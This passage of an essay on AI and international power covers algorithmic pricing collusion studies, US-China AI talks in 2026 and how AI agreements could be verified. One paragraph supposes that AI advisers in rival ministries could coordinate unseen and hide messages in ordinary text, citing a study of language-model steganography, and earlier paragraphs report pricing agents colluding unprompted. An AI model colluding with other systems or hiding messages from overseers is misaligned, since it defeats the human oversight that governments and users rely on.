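Two firms can sustain a cartel if *δ* is at least 0.5, four need 0.75 and ten need 0.9. Two or three dominant AI powers would therefore find it easier to collude than ten would. The formula assumes that members notice cheating immediately. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow (2006) found that real cartels last about five years on average, though some break up within a year and others last for decades.

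Pricing software detects a rival's price cut at once, which removes one of the usual obstacles to collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. With two firms, they still gained 85 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over competitive pricing. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Adding competitors weakened the collusion but did not end it, with the gain falling to 64 per cent for three firms and 56 per cent for four.

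These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far more than a real company would tolerate. Language models are much quicker. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 soon settled on prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in innocent-looking instructions affected the size of the gap. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found some evidence from a real market too. Where two or three German petrol stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted pricing software.

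Competition law mainly forbids agreements, and these programs colluded without making one. Their collusion also weakens the protection that Hardt and colleagues found in competition between two firms, because colluding algorithms learn not to compete for each other's customers.

Governments might face a similar problem if their AI advisers coordinated with one another. Copies of one model in rival ministries could make the same choices without communicating, and models might also hide messages in ordinary text. Sumeet Motwani and colleagues (2024) found that language models had limited ability to hide messages this way, though GPT-4 was markedly better at it than earlier models. If such systems pursued a shared aim, several states could look independent when none of them was, though nobody has observed this in a government.

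Two states could rule jointly without such technology. The United States and China have received more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute since 2022. They could agree to keep advanced chips from everyone else and call this a safety measure, which might be partly true. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that great powers deny AI chips to "rogue actors", which it says include small pariah states as well as terrorists, so someone would have to decide which states qualify.

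The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came from the same mixture of motives. It helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which made almost everyone safer. It also recognised five nuclear powers, which promised to negotiate disarmament, but they still have nuclear weapons. An AI agreement between two powers would be easier to distinguish from a cartel if its limits also applied to those two powers, and if other countries could see the evidence and leave the agreement.

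### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing are still far from ruling jointly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Officials held a first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting such limits (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Before Xi's state visit that month, economic officials also discussed giving each other early warning of possible threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

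During the visit, both governments committed to continuing their dialogue on AI in November and setting up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, though the Chinese statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither statement defines an AI incident or limits what either country may build.

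Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement. It reports only that Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI risks and keep AI under human control. Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

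The talks did not slow the competition over chips. America's new rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies took effect on the day the leaders met. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military understanding, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip curbs to test the improvement in relations. In Fearon's terms, the two governments have begun to reduce misunderstandings but have done nothing about the shift in power that could give one of them a reason to attack.

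How far each could check the other depends on what they promise.

| Promise | What a rival could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Report AI incidents | Whether reports arrive | Silence could mean that nothing happened or that someone hid it |
| Keep a person in military decisions | Very little from outside | A software update can remove the person |
| Limit the largest training runs | Power use, satellite images, inspections of chips | Better methods need fewer chips each year |

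Only the first two came up in the public accounts, and they are the hardest to verify. A drone that waits for a human order looks the same as one that doesn't. States have broken unverifiable promises before. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it.

Limits on developing AI would be easier to check. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. For a deal between rivals to work, inspectors would also have to find violations while the other side still had time to respond. If a secret project needed six months to gain a decisive lead and inspectors found it after one, the other side would have five months to respond. If faster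 AI research cut the project to six weeks, inspectors who still took a month would leave the other side about two weeks.

The incident channel could be useful even without verification, because a government that has lost control of an AI system may want its rival to know that the damage was not deliberate. But the channel works only if the rival answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency.
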